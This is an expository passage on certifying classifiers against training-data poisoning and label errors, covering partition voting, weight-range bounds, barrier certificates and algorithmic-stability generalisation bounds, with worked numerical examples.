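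Changing only two training labels could make a linear classifier label one handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit on the number of label changes needed to change a prediction ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. The lower limits were much weaker. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the average upper limit was 2,542 labels and the average lower limit was 87. The average lower limit is misleading because the limit was zero for 85% of the test points and above 500 for 5%.

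Neither limit guarantees how a trained classifier will behave. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had identified and trained new classifiers, the census test points received the desired label only 33% of the time. Training can produce a different classifier from the one the adversary wants, even if the adversary's classifier fits all the labels.

A high lower limit on robustness can also be misleading when no linear classifier fits the clean data. Suppose the best linear classifier gets 2,000 training labels wrong, and the best one that gives the test point the other label gets 2,001 wrong. The robustness is 2,001, because the definition requires a perfect fit. But a learner that minimises its errors might switch to the second classifier after a single label change.

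### New inputs, random training and systematic errors

A count of certified predictions on a test set directly covers only the inputs in that set. If the test points are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality extends even a joint count to the population, for the same reason as with a perturbation shared by many images. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues guaranteed 5,113 correct answers out of 10,000 when the adversary could corrupt 10 of the 50 parts. This implies, with 95% confidence, an accuracy of at least 49.9% on new images, about 1 percentage point below the test-set figure. With a sample of 50 graph nodes, the bound would be about 17 points below it.

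A loan applicant cares more about the decision on their own application than about a population average. Partition voting can certify the prediction for each new input because it needs only the votes on that input. Since a joint count doesn't identify which predictions survive tampering, it cannot certify individual ones.

Most of these certificates also assume that training is reproducible. Networks usually start from random weights and train on examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can give different answers even without tampering. Chen and colleagues fixed the seed of every random operation so that the same training set always produces the same classifier.

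The certificate must also cover the type of tampering that occurs. A guarantee against changed labels may fail if the adversary inserts new images. Data can also contain errors that no adversary introduced. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) consider cases where past discrimination may have lowered every woman's salary in a dataset by up to $10,000, people may have misreported their height, or a survey may have missed 20 members of a minority. Partition voting offers little protection against such errors, because a bias in the whole dataset affects every part.

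For each kind of error, Meyer and colleagues describe the training sets that accurate data might have produced and ask how much one prediction can vary across them. They can compute this range exactly for a linear model fitted by least squares if the errors are in the labels. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the worst $k$ errors are the ones that move the sum furthest in the harmful direction.

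Suppose the four labels $+1,+1,+1,-1$ have weights 0.35, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weighted sum is 0.75, which is positive, so the classifier answers $+1$. Flipping the first label, which has the largest weight, lowers the sum to 0.05, so no single wrong label can change the answer. Flipping the second label as well lowers the sum to $-0.55$ and changes the answer to $-1$.

Deciding which training sets are possible is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a pay gap could mean that women earned too little or that men earned too much. Meyer and colleagues found that such choices affect which predictions are robust.

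### Bounding the trained weights

One can try to bound the weights that poisoned training could produce, rather than certify predictions one at a time. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, the method computes how far the update could differ if an adversary had replaced up to $k$ examples, and widens the limits accordingly. The final ranges contain the weights from every possible run with at most $k$ replacements.

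To certify an input, a program calculates the range of scores the network could give that input with any weights in these ranges. Suppose a classifier answers "approve" when a single weight times the input exceeds 1. If the weight must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, an input of 2 gives a result between 1.6 and 2.4, so the answer is always "approve". The same weight ranges apply to every input, including new ones, so all the resulting certificates hold at the same time. However, the weight ranges are often wider than necessary, and they widen with longer training and deeper networks.

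In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (ICML 2026), Taheri and Zamani also bound the final weights, but they allow training to be random. They treat training as a system that moves randomly from one set of weights to the next, and look for a barrier certificate, which limits the probability that training ends with weights outside a safe set.

A standard barrier certificate is a nonnegative function of the weights. It is at most $\gamma$ at the start, at least 1 outside the safe set, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. The probability of leaving the safe set within $T$ steps is then at most $\gamma+cT$. With $\gamma=0.01$, $c=0.00001$ and 2,000 steps, the bound is 3%.

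Taheri and Zamani represent this function with a neural network and check its conditions on a sample of cases, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. They report results for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and criticise earlier methods for ignoring randomness and often certifying only single points. But their certified budget is the largest at which the trained model stays accurate overall, with a certain probability. The loan applicant is therefore again unprotected unless every set of weights in the safe set gives the same answer on that application.

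### Algorithmic stability

The effect of changed training data also matters when nobody has tampered with it, because it limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. A learning algorithm has algorithmic stability if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the resulting classifier. In the strictest version, uniform stability, the measure is

$$\tau=\sup_{S,\,i,\,z_i',\,z}\ \big|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S^{(i)}},z)\big| ,$$

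where $z$ is a labelled example, $\ell$ is the loss and $S^{(i)}$ is the training set with its $i$-th example replaced by $z_i'$. A smaller $\tau$ means a more stable algorithm.

This differs from point stability, which concerns changes to the input of a finished classifier. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same network has $\tau=0$, even if tiny changes to an input can change that network's answers. Conversely, an algorithm that returns either "always cat" or "always dog", depending on the first training label, is very unstable, even though both classifiers are stable at every input.

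Let $R(A_S)$ be the expected loss on the population and $\hat R_S(A_S)$ the average loss on the $n$ training examples. If the training examples $z_i$ and their replacements $z_i'$ are independent draws from the population, then

$$\mathbb E\big[R(A_S)-\hat R_S(A_S)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(A_{S^{(i)}},z_i)-\ell(A_S,z_i)\big]\ \le\ \tau .$$

The classifier $A_S$ is trained on $z_i$, but $A_{S^{(i)}}$ is not, so the expected loss of $A_{S^{(i)}}$ on $z_i$ equals its expected population loss. The losses of the two classifiers differ by at most $\tau$, so $\tau$ also bounds the expected gap.

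This gives no useful guarantee for the earlier classifier that was right only within 0.01 of its ten training points. If we replace the training point 0.05 with 0.07, the answer at 0.05 changes from right to wrong, so $\tau$ is 1 when the loss counts errors.

Computing $\tau$ for a neural network is usually impossible because it covers every training set. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker begin with a quantity they can bound, the largest change in loss from one replacement in the training set they actually have. Call it $\tau(S)$. On its own, it does not limit the expected gap, because the algorithm might be much more sensitive on other training sets that were just as likely. They therefore include those sets but give less weight to distant ones:

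$$B_\beta(S)=\sup_{S^*}\ \tau(S^*)\,e^{-\beta d(S,S^*)},$$

where $d$ counts the examples that differ. Replacing one example in $S$ can change the logarithm of $B_\beta$ by at most $\beta$. A function that depends so little on each example is unlikely to be far below its typical value on a random training set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

$$\mathbb E\big[R(A_S)-\hat R_S(A_S)\big]\ \le\ B_\beta(S_{\text{obs}})\cdot\exp\!\left(\beta\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{n\beta^2}{8}\right),$$

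where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed training set. With their usual choice of $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last factor is about 3.9.

Abstract Gradient Training gives a bound on $B_\beta$. Its weight ranges for $k+1$ replacements limit $\tau(S^*)$ for every training set that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ examples. Another run, in which all $n$ examples can change, gives an overall limit on how much the loss can vary.

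Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, so $\beta=0.01$. Assume $\tau(S^*)$ is at most 0.02 for all training sets that differ in fewer than 600 examples, and at most 5 for the rest. For the rest, the factor is at most $e^{-6}$, which reduces the bound of 5 to about 0.012. So $B_\beta$ is at most 0.02, and the expected gap is at most about 0.077.

In the experiments, these bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier valid ones. The tests included small networks on MNIST and final classification layers on top of an image network or a language model. Some earlier bounds that use numerical estimates in place of quantities that are hard to compute were about as tight, but one of them repeatedly fell below the true gap. The new bounds became looser as networks got deeper, because the weight ranges include combinations that no training run would produce.

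The guarantee concerns the average gap over random training sets, and a particular network's gap may be larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also give a bound for the particular network. But with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it multiplies the largest possible change in loss between any two training sets by about 246, so it will rarely be useful. Developers with that many fresh labelled examples can do better by testing the network on them.

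The experiments measured ordinary loss, so they do not explain the large gaps in robust accuracy that follow adversarial training. In principle, the same theorem applies if $\ell$ is the worst loss within a perturbation budget, but the verifier would have to bound that loss over all permitted perturbations and all possible weights at once, which would probably make the bounds even looser.
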